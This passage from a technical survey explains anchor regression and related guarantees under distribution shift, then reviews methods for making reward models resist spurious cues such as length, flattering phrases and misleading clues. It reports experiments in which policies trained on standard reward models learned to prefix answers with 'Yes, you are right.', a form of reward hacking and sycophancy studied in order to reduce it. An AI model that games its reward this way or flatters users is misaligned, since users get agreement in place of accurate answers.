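The causal predictor's error is 5 whatever the value of *t*. Setting the two equal gives the break-even shift,

$$t^2 = 2\gamma + 2$$

This break-even formula is derived from the example, not quoted from the paper. Anchor regression has lower error than the causal predictor for shifts below the break-even point and higher error for shifts above it.

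| Predictor | Coefficient | Error at *t* = 0 | Error at *t* = 2 | Error at *t* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 5.00 | 47.67 |
| γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.35 | 12.18 |
| Causal | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With γ = 5, the guarantee covers shifts up to about 2.24, but the fitted predictor beats the causal predictor until the shift reaches about 3.46. In this example the break-even shift is always more than 1.4 times the stated limit, so a developer can underestimate the shift by a factor of 1.4 and still do no worse than with the causal predictor.

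Beyond that point, setting γ too low can add far more error than setting it too high, because the added error grows with the square of the shift, without limit. Setting γ too high adds at most 2 points, since no coefficient has an error below 3 and the causal predictor's error is 5. The benefit of stating a bound shrinks as the bound grows. For shifts within the bound, anchor regression's worst error is 5 − 4/(γ + 2), which is 0.57 below the causal predictor's error at γ = 5 but only 0.04 below it at γ = 98.

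### Who chooses γ

Ordinary least squares is anchor regression with γ = 1, so it already minimizes worst-case error over shifts up to the average squared size of those in training. A developer who pools data from varied environments gets this protection without any special method. That may be one reason models that used every feature did so well on new domains in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* Setting γ above 1 helps only if deployment differs from the training environments more than they differ from one another.

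The training data cannot show whether it will. They supply the unit in which γ measures shifts, but not how many units to expect. In the worked example, the same training data can be followed by a deployment with *t* = 0, where the best coefficient is 2, or by one with *t* = 10, where it is close to 1. More training data would make the estimate for each γ more precise but would not help in choosing γ.

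Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend choosing γ by cross-validation. The developer holds out whole environments and keeps the γ that minimizes a chosen quantile of the errors across them, such as the 90th percentile. They say this works only if future variation resembles the variation in the training data. Cross-validation can't test a predictor on shifts larger than any in the data.

They tried this on the bicycle-rental records from the previous section, treating each day as a separate environment. A γ of about 2 minimized the 90th percentile of daily error, reducing it by 10% compared with least squares. A γ of about 0.35 minimized the 5th percentile. Larger values of γ lowered the error on the worst days and slightly raised it on the best ones, as the theorem predicts. The gain is modest, and the data cover only two years in one city.

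If all the variables are Gaussian, γ also determines which percentile of the error across anchor values is minimised. The 95th percentile corresponds to γ = 3.84, which is the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A developer can therefore choose what share of situations to cover instead of a shift size, provided the situations are like those in training. Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against using the formula for real data, which are rarely Gaussian.

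Kostin and colleagues note that a developer who has unlabelled inputs from deployment can use them to calculate a bound on the shift. In the worked example, the average of *X*² at deployment is *t*² + 2, so the developer can get an upper limit on *t*² without observing *Y*. The developer gets such inputs only after the shift has happened, and the calculation assumes that the shift affects the features and not the target or the confounder.

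### When the hidden confounder shifts

The causal coefficient is safe in the worked example because the shift moves *X*. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a second example in which the shift moves the hidden confounder instead. They assume earlier experiments have established that the direct effect of *X* on *Y* is again 1. At every shift size they compare, a predictor using this correct causal coefficient has a higher error than anchor regression with γ = 0, 1 or 5.

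A variant of the worked example shows why. Let the anchor act on *H*, so that

$$H = A + \varepsilon_H, \qquad X = H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$$

When *H* rises by *t*, *X* also rises by *t* but *Y* rises by 3*t*. The causal predictor accounts for only a third of the rise in *Y*, and its error is 5 + 4*t*², which is 5 with no shift, 21 at *t* = 2 and 405 at *t* = 10. Anchor regression's coefficient is now (3γ + 4)/(γ + 2), and its error happens to follow the same formula as before, so the first two rows of the table still hold. Its error is lower than the causal predictor's for every *t* and γ.

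As γ grows, the coefficient approaches 3, and at 3 the confounder cancels out of the residual and the error is a constant 5. The invariant predictor therefore differs from the causal predictor here. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (Oberst, Thams and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule for a simple graph in which an unrecorded variable, such as smoking, affects both a patient's current health and a later outcome. The coefficient that keeps the error constant under any change in smoking is the causal effect of current health plus the ratio of smoking's effect on the outcome to its effect on current health. In the variant above, that is 1 + 2/1 = 3.

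A shift that acts directly on the target can also separate the two. In *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) simulate two environments that differ in the target and in two features. The first feature causes the target and the second is an effect of it, so their causal coefficients are 1 and 0. The most robust coefficients they estimate are 0.44 and −0.92, which put most of the weight on the feature with no causal influence.

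Confounder shifts also affect reward models. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's medical example, the confounder is expertise, which shifts when lay users arrive. Knowing exactly how jargon affects a given user's choice would not be enough to predict the new users' choices.

### Anchors measured with noise

Smoking and social status seldom appear in a dataset directly, and a developer may have only a rough proxy such as a questionnaire answer. Oberst and colleagues work out what happens to the guarantee when the proxy takes the place of the anchor. With one anchor variable, the penalty shrinks by the factor ρ, the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the true anchor. The predictor is then protected up to a bound of

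$$1 + (\gamma - 1)\rho$$

instead of γ. If half of the proxy's variance is noise, a developer who asks for γ = 5 gets γ = 3. In the first worked example the coefficient would be 1.4 instead of 1.29, and the break-even shift would fall from 3.46 to 2.83. Nothing in the output would show the difference.

A developer who knew ρ could raise γ to compensate, but ρ generally can't be identified from data with a single proxy. The problem is harder with several anchor variables, because noise can hide some directions of variation more than others. A single γ large enough to compensate for the noisy directions then overprotects in the directions measured cleanly.

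A second proxy solves the problem if its noise is independent of the first one's. For an anchor *A*, a residual *R* and proxies *W* and *Z*, the two versions of the penalty are

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[RW]^2}{\mathbb{E}[W^2]} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[RW]\,\mathbb{E}[RZ]}{\mathbb{E}[WZ]}$$

In the first version, the noise in *W* inflates the denominator. In the second, the noise in *W* and the noise in *Z* are independent, so they average out of the product *WZ* and the penalty is the same as with the true anchor. Oberst and colleagues prove that the second version restores the full guarantee, provided both proxies respond to every direction in which the anchor varies.

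With enough data, a single noisy proxy is enough to find the fully invariant predictor, because under mild conditions the noisy penalty is zero exactly when the true penalty is. Noise in the anchor is a problem only for developers who want protection against shifts up to a particular size.

### Rare, large shifts

Anchor regression describes the training shifts by their average square, which can misrepresent them if most are small and a few are large. In Londschien's example with two features, the first feature shifts by 1 in either direction in 90% of the training data, and the second shifts by 3 in the other 10%. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both features, so covering the rare shift requires γ = 10. But γ applies to both features, so the predictor also guards against shifts of 3 in the first feature, which never moved by more than 1. This reduces accuracy in the common environments.

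To fix this, Londschien averages the squared mean residuals over the worst fraction α of the data instead of all of it. With α = 0.1, the rare shift is already covered at γ = 1. For a small enough α, the protected set contains every training shift, the reverse of each one, and all mixtures of these, all scaled by √γ.

Londschien tested the method on New York taxi fares, with the 261 pickup zones as environments. The models trained on about six million trips from July 2019 and predicted fares in April 2020, during the pandemic. Lowering α and γ together reduced the average error in the worst tenth of zones without much change in the overall average. The result held for linear models, boosted trees and a small neural network, although the theorem covers only linear models.

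The tail average uses fewer environments, so its estimates are noisier. If the training shifts have an elliptical distribution, such as a Gaussian, ordinary anchor regression can give the same protection with less noise. A developer therefore has to judge how the likely shifts are distributed as well as how large they are.

### Guarantees from two datasets

Sometimes a developer has data from before and after a change but no record of what changed. Kania and Wit (2022), in *Causal Regularization*, show that two such datasets are enough for a guarantee, as long as the change acts on the features and leaves the target's own equation alone. Let *R*₀(*b*) be a predictor's error in the unshifted data and *R*₁(*b*) its error in the shifted data. Their worst-case formula can be rearranged as

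$$\sup R(b) = R_0(b) + \gamma\,\big(R_1(b) - R_0(b)\big)$$

where γ is now relative to the shift in the second dataset. In the first worked example, the least-squares predictor has an error of 3.22 at *t* = 0 and 3.67 at *t* = 1. Extending that difference to γ = 5 gives 5.44, which is exactly its error at *t* = √5. The formula also makes the trade-off between in-sample and out-of-sample risk explicit. Minimising the two measured errors together gives pooled least squares, while putting more weight on their difference gives a predictor with a higher training error that rises more slowly as the shift grows.

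Both errors must be estimated from finite samples. For Gaussian data, Kania and Wit bound the worst-case error by its estimated value plus a margin. The margin is proportional to γ and roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the smaller sample size. Keeping the same margin when γ is ten times larger therefore takes about a hundred times as much data.

Sampling noise also weakens the case for full invariance. In simulations with 250 or 1,000 observations per dataset, the fully invariant estimate varied so much from sample to sample that less extreme settings did much better, even in tests where the shift had up to 1,000 times its training variance. Kania and Wit also predicted demand at a New York fish market from prices, using stormy and fair days as the two datasets and Wednesdays as the test. Their method had a lower error than the fully invariant estimate in all 1,000 resamples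 of the Wednesday data. The resamples reuse the same few Wednesdays, so this is much weaker evidence than 1,000 separate tests.

Kania and Wit write that the largest future shift is generally unknown. Their version of cross-validation selects the predictor whose error on held-out cases differs least between the two datasets, without estimating the size of the shift. This is the right target if shifts can be arbitrarily strong, and with enough data the procedure converges to the fully invariant predictor. A developer who expects moderate shifts would lose accuracy unnecessarily by using it, and so still has to set γ by judgement.

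Berarducci and colleagues drop the causal model. They need only two training environments in which the variables have finite variances, and both may contain shifts. In one of their examples, a causal arrow even points in opposite directions in the two environments. They derive an exact formula for the worst-case error over all distributions whose averages of squares and products stay within a stated limit. The limit is the average of the two environments' values plus a multiple of the difference between them. A developer has to argue that deployment will stay within this limit, but no longer has to defend a causal graph. Raising the multiple adds no protection against shifts in directions where the two environments don't differ.

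## Shifts in directions the training data never showed

Anchor regression protects only against larger versions of the shifts in its training data. Kostin and colleagues work out what a developer can guarantee when deployment brings a kind of shift absent from that data.

The analysis concerns directions, which are combinations of features that move together. If every training shift raised two features by the same amount, then a shift that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount is in an unseen direction, even though both features varied in training. The data determine the sum of the two features' effects on the target, but not each effect separately.

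### What the training data leave open

Kostin and colleagues assume that in each environment *e*

$$X_e = A_e + \eta, \qquad Y_e = X_e^\top \beta^\star + \xi$$

The shift *A*ₑ moves the features, β* holds the causal coefficients, and a hidden confounder can make the two noise terms η and ξ correlated. Only *A*ₑ changes between environments. One training environment, the reference, has no shift. Comparing any other environment *e* with the reference gives

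$$\mathbb{E}[X_eY_e] - \mathbb{E}[X_0Y_0] = \mathbb{E}[A_eA_e^\top]\,\beta^\star$$

The developer can measure the left side. On the right side, β* appears only in products with shifts that occurred, so the comparison determines the coefficients only along the directions of those shifts.

For example, suppose a feature *X* never shifted in training and is uncorrelated with the other features. Its variance is 8 and its covariance with the target is 4. The causal coefficient of *X* might be 0.5 with no confounding, since 0.5 × 8 = 4. It might also be −1, with a confounder adding 12 to the covariance, or 1, with a confounder subtracting 4. All three explanations fit the training data equally well, and more data from the same environments would not distinguish them.

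If something raises *X* by *t* at deployment, the target rises by 0.5*t*, falls by *t* or rises by *t*, depending on which explanation is true. The training data therefore determine only a set of possible values for a predictor's worst-case error. Kostin and colleagues call this partial identification of the robust risk. For shifts in directions the training data did show, every explanation that fits the data gives the same worst-case error, so anchor regression's guarantee holds even when some of β* is unknown.

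Partial identification also rules out full invariance in this model. Only the predictor that uses the true causal coefficient has constant error under every shift in *X*, and the training data don't determine that coefficient.

### The new term in the worst-case error

Kostin and colleagues take the worst case over the unknown coefficients as well as over the shifts. For a predictor with coefficients *b*, the result is

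$$R_0(b) + \gamma\,(\beta_{\text{seen}} - b)^\top V (\beta_{\text{seen}} - b) + \gamma'\big(C + \lVert b_{\text{unseen}} \rVert\big)^2$$

*R*₀(*b*) is the ordinary error in the reference environment. The middle term covers seen directions. In it, *V* is the average squared training shift, written as a matrix, and β_seen is the part of β* that training determines. The last term is new:

- γ′ is the largest average squared shift the developer expects in the unseen directions.
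- *b*_unseen is the part of the predictor's coefficients that lies in those directions, and the double bars denote its length.
- *C* is the greatest length that the undetermined part of β* could have.

The developer has to derive *C* from an assumed limit on the length of the whole vector β*. If that limit is 1.25 and the part determined by training has length 0.75, then *C* is √(1.25² − 0.75²), or 1. Without a limit, the worst-case error under an unseen shift would be infinite.

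*C* and the predictor's own weight add together because the true coefficient may have the opposite sign. Let *C* be 1 in the example. A predictor with weight 0.5 on *X* predicts that the target will rise by 0.5*t*. In the worst case the target falls by *t*, so the prediction is off by 1.5*t* and the penalty is 2.25γ′. A predictor with zero weight is off by at most *t* whether the target rises or falls, so its penalty is γ′.

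Least squares would choose the weight 4/8 = 0.5, which reduces the ordinary error by 4²/8 = 2. The added penalty is 1.25γ′, so the reduction exceeds the penalty only when γ′ is below 2/1.25 = 1.6. This limit is low, because a γ′ of 1.6 allows a shift of only about 1.26, less than half of the feature's standard deviation of 2.83. A shift of that size wouldn't make any single input look unusual, but if every input moved that far in the same direction, the feature could stop being worth using.

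The developer can also choose a weight between 0 and 0.5. Minimising the total in this example gives

$$b = \frac{4-\gamma'}{8+\gamma'}$$

for γ′ up to 4, and zero beyond that. The table assumes an ordinary error of 3 without the feature, or 1 with weight 0.5, and leaves out shifts in seen directions.

| γ′ | Worst error, weight 0.5 | Worst error, weight 0 | Best weight | Worst error, best weight |
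|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.25 | 4 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 1.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 10 | 23.5 | 13 | 0 | 13 |

Kostin and colleagues say the best predictor "abstains" in a direction once the unseen shift is large enough, meaning that it puts no weight on that direction. It still returns a number for every input, so a reward model that abstained in this sense would still score every answer.

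In the example, abstaining becomes best at 4/*C*, so a developer who allows for a larger hidden effect should abstain sooner. *Unveiling Invariant and Transferable Latent Factors Across Heterogeneous Environments via ATLAS* (2026) reaches a stricter conclusion in a different model, where a few hidden factors generate the data. Without extra data to identify the useful factors, adding any information from the unidentified factors to the invariant ones makes the worst-case prediction strictly worse.

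### Why no algorithm can avoid the growth

When the shift is in a direction the training data showed, the best achievable error levels off as the shift grows, because the predictor can approach the invariant coefficient. In the earlier worked example of anchor regression, that error never exceeded 5.

In an unseen direction, the best achievable error grows at least as fast as *C*²γ′. In the example with *C* = 1, the true coefficient may be 1 or −1, and no algorithm can determine which is correct because both produce the same training data. Whatever weight *b* the developer chooses, at least one of the squared gaps, (1 − *b*)² and (−1 − *b*)², is at least 1. Because the target may depend on *X*, even the abstaining predictor's error grows without limit, though abstaining slows the growth.

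For anchor regression and least squares, the error grows at the rate (*C* + weight)², where the weight is the one each method places on the unseen direction. Raising γ doesn't generally remove that weight. In the example it has no effect, because *X* is uncorrelated with the features that shifted, so anchor regression keeps the weight at 0.5 for every γ and its penalty stays at 2.25γ′.

Raising γ can even increase the weight on a feature that did not shift in training. Take two features whose noise has variance 1 and correlation 0.5. Only the first has shifted, with an average squared shift of 1. After subtracting the first feature's causal effect from the target, let each feature have a covariance of 1 with what remains. With these numbers, Kostin and colleagues' formula gives the second feature a weight of 0.86 under least squares and almost 1 under anchor regression with γ = 50. Raising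 γ makes the predictor rely less on the first feature as a proxy for the confounder and more on the second. This protects it against shifts in the first feature but leaves it more exposed to a new shift in the second.

Anchor regression is close to the best possible method when unseen shifts are very small. If all the shifts at deployment are in unseen directions, it limits the growth of the error no better than least squares does.

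These comparisons assume the least favourable coefficient, which may be far too pessimistic. If the true coefficient in the first example is 0.5, as least squares suggests, the least-squares predictor's error stays at 1 under any shift in *X*. The abstaining predictor's error is 3 + 0.25γ′, so abstaining is worse at every γ′. A developer who thought true coefficients of 1 and −1 equally likely, and cared about average error, would prefer a weight of 0.5 to zero until γ′ reached 8, rather than the worst-case threshold of 1.6. The case for abstaining therefore depends on how plausible strong confounding is, and on how much worse a rare large error is than a frequent small one.

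### Simulations and gene expression

Kostin and colleagues first tested the theory on simulated data with 15 features. They trained on a reference environment and six others, each of which shifted the feature averages in a different random direction, so nine directions remained unseen. They chose the true coefficients in the unseen directions to oppose the ones that least squares would pick up.

In one test, the deployment shifts stayed in directions seen in training while γ rose from 0 to 10. The error levelled off for anchor regression and for the new predictor, which minimises the full formula, but rose steadily for least squares. In the other test, γ stayed at 40 and a shift in two unseen directions grew from γ′ = 0 to γ′ = 2. Every method's error rose linearly, but much more steeply for anchor regression and least squares than for the new predictor, whose error stayed close to the theoretical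 minimum. These results confirm the calculation, but the conditions were favourable because the data followed the assumed model and the researchers gave the new predictor the correct γ′.

The second experiment used real data, which weren't guaranteed to follow the model. The data come from *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq* (Replogle, Saunders and colleagues, 2022). In that study, researchers suppressed one gene at a time in human cells and measured the activity of the others. Kostin and colleagues selected 28 genes that are always active in untreated cells and predicted the activity of each from the three genes most strongly correlated with it.

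Each training set had 10,691 untreated cells and only 20 cells in which one of the three predictor genes was suppressed. Each test cell had either that gene suppressed or one of the other two, which were never suppressed in training. The share of test cells with one of the other two suppressed was 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The researchers varied the strength of the shift by keeping only the suppressed cells closest to normal, from the closest 10% up to the closest 90%.

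When the test data included no unfamiliar suppressions, the best methods were anchor regression and DRIG, a successor that also uses changes in variance. When it included any, both did worse than least squares. The new predictor then did better than all of them, and its lead grew with the share of unfamiliar suppressions. Its error also stayed fairly stable as the shifts got stronger, while the errors of the earlier invariance methods rose considerably. The two-feature calculation would predict that anchor regression does worse than least squares here if the three genes are correlated with one another, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

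A developer who tested only on stronger versions of the training shift would have chosen anchor regression, which was the wrong method for three of the four test mixtures. The experiment is small, with three features per problem and the same settings throughout (γ = 50 and *C* = 1). The test also suited the new predictor, which was designed for unseen shifts. But the predictor's success on real cells, where effects may not be linear, is some evidence that the approach tolerates violations of its assumptions.

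### Making an unseen direction a seen one

We can estimate γ′, like γ, from unlabelled deployment inputs, but estimating the missing coefficient requires observing how the target responds.

Developers can collect training data under a new shift, and Kostin and colleagues suggest using their formula to choose the shift. For a given predictor, the developer would calculate which of the coefficients consistent with the data would make it perform worst, then choose the next intervention to improve that worst case. They leave testing this to future work.

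Another remedy is a small set of labelled examples from deployment. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, a follow-up by Kostin, Yang and others, shows how many the developer needs to choose between two predictors whose errors after the shift differ by Δ: on the order of 1/Δ, plus a minimum that grows with the number of features. With far fewer than 1/Δ examples, no algorithm can reliably match the better predictor.

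In the follow-up's example, a model using every feature has an error of 1/3 + *t*²/9 after a shift of size *t*. A model that omits a shifted symptom has an error of 1/2. At *t* = 5 the errors differ by about 2.6, so a few labels are enough to show which model is better. At *t* = 1.2 they differ by only 0.007. Telling the models apart would take many more labels, but choosing the wrong one would add little error. Labels therefore help most after large shifts, provided the developer can wait for them and the errors made in the meantime can be undone.

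### From linear models to reward models

Like anchor regression's guarantee, the exact formula requires a linear model with additive shifts. It also requires that the shifts not change the target's equation or the hidden confounders. Kostin and colleagues leave extensions to nonlinear models and classification for future work, and a neural reward model would need both extensions.

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) offers a related approach that does cover classifiers. It bounds a classifier's worst error in a new setting using data from other settings and an assumed causal diagram. In one example, a classifier has error rates of 3% and 5% in the two training domains and 4% in the new one. These rates are nearly the best possible in all three domains, although the classifier neither relies only on causes nor minimises training error. The developer has to supply the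 diagram, which is difficult for free text.

Neural networks can satisfy the linear assumptions if those assumptions hold in the network's internal representation. *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (Sola, Bühlmann and Shen, 2025) uses environment labels to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs and reconstructs them, and then fits DRIG to the compressed features. The guarantee requires the autoencoder to recover the underlying variables up to a linear transformation and an offset, and the shifts to be additive in those variables. It covers only shifts within a multiple of the training variation, which excludes shifts in directions absent from the training data.

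Many reward models compute their score as a weighted sum of the activations in the network's last layer. Kostin and colleagues' formula would apply to those weights if human preferences were linear in the activations and a change in users or answers only added a shift to them, but ordinary reward-model training enforces neither condition. Even if both held, the training environments could leave most directions unseen, because a last layer can have thousands of activations and an environment that differs only in its averages adds at most one seen direction. Environments that also differ in how the activations vary can add more.

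The linear growth rate and the threshold for abstaining therefore don't carry over numerically to neural reward models, but the argument behind them doesn't depend on linearity. If two explanations of the raters' choices agree on every comparison in the training data but disagree about a new kind of answer, no training method can determine from those comparisons which one is right.

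## Reward models trained to resist shifts in preference data

To make a reward model more robust, a developer has to supplement the raters' comparisons with the name of an attribute the score should ignore, a set of edited answers, the raters' reasons for their choices, or an assumption built into the network. Support for each method comes mostly from experiments.

### Penalizing a named attribute

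Length and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user whatever the truth) are among the unstable features that researchers most often try to remove. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, aim for counterfactual invariance, which means that making an answer longer or shorter should not change its score. Checking this directly would take two versions of every answer, which are hard to produce, so the researchers impose the weaker condition that scores have the same distribution at every length.

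The developer names the attribute, sorts the answers into bins by its value, and trains the reward model to minimise

$$\text{preference loss} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

Here *P*ₘ is the distribution of scores in bin *m*, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. An unconditional version of the penalty compares all answers across bins. A conditional version compares chosen answers only with chosen answers, and rejected answers only with rejected ones.

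The invented example of correctness and length shows why the choice between the unconditional and conditional penalties matters. Suppose the correctness-only reward model gives correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0, except in subtle pairs, where it gives both answers 0.5. The longer answers average 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.68, and the shorter ones average 0.32, because longer answers are more often correct. The unconditional penalty would therefore push the model away from scoring correctness, even though the model ignores length. Among the chosen answers, long and short ones both average 0.8, so the conditional penalty is zero. It would rise above zero if the model gave a bonus for length in the subtle pairs.

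To test the method on sycophancy, Wang and colleagues used prompts in which the user suggests an answer but is unsure of it. They added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the chosen response with 80% probability and the rejected one with 20% probability. They then trained policies against each reward model and sampled 50 responses to every test prompt. With a standard reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase on 92.67% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced that share to 62.64% and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.78%.

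The prompt template inserted the correct answer as the user's guess, so the phrase was always true. The experiment shows that the penalty can stop a policy from picking up a named phrase, but it did not test whether the policy agrees less with users who are wrong.

A further experiment used film, restaurant and shoe reviews. The researchers filtered each dataset so that every positive review was linked to one concept, such as music in films, and then measured how accurately the trained policies classified sentiment. On the restaurant reviews, the conditional penalty raised accuracy for every concept, from between 59% and 79% to above 97%. On the film reviews, it lowered average accuracy from 74% to about 61% where the concept was absent and about 58% where it was present. The unconditional penalty raised both film figures to 88%. Wang and colleagues leave the reason for the difference to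 future work, so developers can only choose between the two penalties by trying both.

### Editing one quality at a time

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, change the training data instead of the loss on existing pairs. In their method, Crome, they first prompt a language model to name five qualities that make an answer good, such as factuality or relevance. The language model then rewrites each answer to be better or worse in one of those qualities, changing as little else as possible. Each original and its rewrite form a new training pair, with the better version labelled as preferred. The method doesn't require a list of the attributes to ignore.

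Crome also creates ties. It takes two existing answers, attaches them to an unrelated question, and labels them equally good. Neither one answers the new question, so no difference between them in length, format or tone should earn a higher score. For a tied pair with a score gap Δ, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

which is smallest, at about 0.69, when the gap is zero. The 1.39-point length bonus from the invented example would raise it to 0.92.

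The researchers kept only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranked incorrectly or with low confidence. The final training set was about 3.5 times the size of the original, UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 pairs. They measured accuracy under shift on reWordBench, a benchmark that alters prompts and answers in ways meant to preserve their meaning, such as by paraphrasing them, adding typos or appending irrelevant code. A standard reward model scored 74.55% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and 59.97% on reWordBench. Crome scored 74.02% and 72.71%, about half a point lower on UltraFeedback and almost 13 points higher on reWordBench. With Bradley–Terry reward models, Crome's training changed accuracy from 74.60% to 74.00% on UltraFeedback and from 61.48% to 69.81% on reWordBench.

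The ties contribute to this result, since every version with ties or similar neutral pairs did better than one trained on the quality edits alone. But the ties use unrelated questions, so a network could satisfy all of them by learning to reward length only when an answer is relevant, and it would still favour padding in real use. The reWordBench gains suggest that Crome's models don't depend on such a rule for the alterations tested there.

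Srivastava and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant attributes. This would explain how a few well-chosen edits could protect against many attributes nobody has listed. The proof assumes that the edits are perfect and that no irrelevant attribute is an effect of a relevant one. The second assumption fails for length whenever an answer is longer because it is more complete.

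### Splitting the representation

A developer can also try to separate relevant from irrelevant information inside the network. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that penalties like Wang and colleagues' require someone to anticipate what a policy will exploit. Their model, CausalRM, takes the language model's internal summary of a prompt and answer and encodes it as two lists of numbers, a "causal" list with 128 entries and a "non-causal" list with 512. The score depends only on the causal list.

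Three further terms in the loss shape the lists:

- An adversary tries to predict the raters' choices from the non-causal list, while the encoder learns to make those predictions fail.
- A reconstruction term requires the two lists together to reproduce the original summary, so the encoder can't simply discard most of it.
- A compression term limits how much information each list carries.

CausalRM had higher average accuracy than a standard reward model on both the training distribution and shifted data. In mathematics, it scored 70.1% against the standard model's 67.9% on the training distribution, and 85.6% against 83.0% on five other problem sets. In dialogue, it scored 72.3% against 70.6% on the training distribution, and 62.3% against 59.7% on shifted data. It did slightly worse on some subsets, including the MATH problems in the training distribution, where it scored 58.4% against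 60.2%.

The researchers also added a false clue to the dialogue training data, putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, every answer had a 30% chance of getting the phrase, so it no longer indicated which answer was better. Compared with models trained and tested without the phrase, the standard model's accuracy on the familiar datasets was 11.4 points lower, at 59.2%, and CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower, at 70.6%.

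It isn't obvious why CausalRM resists the phrase. The loss rewards the causal list for predicting the choices and penalizes the non-causal list for doing so, so a phrase that predicts the choices in training should end up in the causal list, whether or not it causes anything. Compression may explain the resistance, because InfoRM, an earlier model with a similar compression term but no second list, lost only 4.0 points. The names of the two lists describe what the designers intended, but nothing in the loss guarantees that the causal list holds only stable features.

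### Recording the rater's reason

Suppose a robot's trainer always prefers that it pick up the large red box rather than the small blue one. The comparisons fit a preference for size and a preference for redness equally well, but the trainer could resolve the ambiguity by adding "because it is larger". *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents ReCouPLe, a method that uses such reasons.

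A network represents each robot trajectory as a vector φ. A language model with fixed weights turns the stated reason into another vector, ψ, and the method splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

Each part contributes to the trajectory's score. Training fits the trainer's choices using only the contribution along the stated reason. A strict version also penalizes any difference in the remaining contribution between two trajectories. A looser version requires only that the stated reason account for more of the preference than the remaining contribution does.

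Hwang and colleagues tested this in simulated tasks where a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always the same colour within a task, and the test swapped the cubes' colours. A standard model trained on camera images from two tasks was 87.0% accurate on the picking task with the original colours and 16.7% accurate after the swap. The strict version of ReCouPLe scored 98.0% and 70.7%.

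In another test, background colour was the misleading clue, and the reasons varied from pair to pair. After the researchers swapped the backgrounds, the baseline scored 23.3% on a pushing task and the looser version of ReCouPLe scored 79.3%. On a similar task with a wall, they scored 11.3% and 90.0%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the baseline had learned to follow the background. The researchers don't report accuracy with the original backgrounds for this test, so it doesn't show whether ReCouPLe reduced accuracy there.

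More varied training also helped, even without reasons. In the image-based cube experiment, the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others. Going from two tasks to four raised the standard model's accuracy on the swapped picking task from 16.7% to 53.3%, and ReCouPLe's to 96.0%. Reasons were useful even when only some pairs had them. In a version of the picking task without images, the strict method scored 82.0% after the swap when every pair had a reason and 78.3% when a quarter of them did.

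All these reasons came from a program that had access to the true reward. People may misreport why they prefer something or mention only one of several causes, and Hwang and colleagues name noisy reasons as a limitation.

### Training against a bounded set of shifts

The methods above try to remove particular signals from the score. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) keeps every signal and limits how far the preference data may shift, as anchor regression does for linear models. It applies this idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the policy's probabilities, relative to a reference policy's, as an implicit score.

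The developer sets separate limits on three kinds of shift. The mix of user groups can change, so training gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. Prompts can change, so training perturbs their internal representations in the direction that does the most harm. Preferences can change too, so training assumes that up to a fraction *f* of the labels could flip. If *m* is the gap between the implicit scores of the chosen and rejected answers, the worst-case loss for a pair is

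$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + f\max(m, 0)$$

Ordinary DPO has *f* = 0, and its loss keeps falling as the gap widens. With *f* above zero, the loss is lowest when the gap is ln((1 − *f*)/*f*), which is 2.94 at *f* = 0.05 and 1.39 at *f* = 0.2. At *f* = 0.5 that gap is zero, and the policy learns no preference from the pair.

Jian and Yang tested the method on texts labelled by emotion. They changed the mix of groups, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, altered the scoring rule behind the preferences, and then made all three changes at once. With a small Qwen model, DPO's accuracy was 86.87% without a shift and 82.60% under the combined shift. TPO scored 86.95% and 85.25%. WDPO, an earlier method that puts a single limit on shifts of the preference data as a whole, scored 84.87% and 84.21%. Both methods beat DPO under the combined shift, but only WDPO was less accurate than DPO without a shift,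 by two points. With a small Llama model, WDPO was less accurate than DPO with and without the combined shift.

The tests used the same three kinds of shift that TPO assumes, which favours it. The best limit also varied between models. On a test of instruction-following, a model with 8 billion parameters did best with *f* = 0.005, and one with 3 billion did best with *f* = 0.05, the largest value the researchers tried for it.

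### Whether invariance costs accuracy

The linear theory predicts that a model which ignores unstable features will be less accurate when nothing shifts. Most of these experiments don't show this loss, but Le and colleagues report a severe one. They studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the comparisons used to train a larger one. In a method called SEAM, the larger model writes reasons based on general principles, and the small model then chooses the labels. The researchers' own method, ANCHOR, penalizes the larger model when its internal representations move far from where they were before training.

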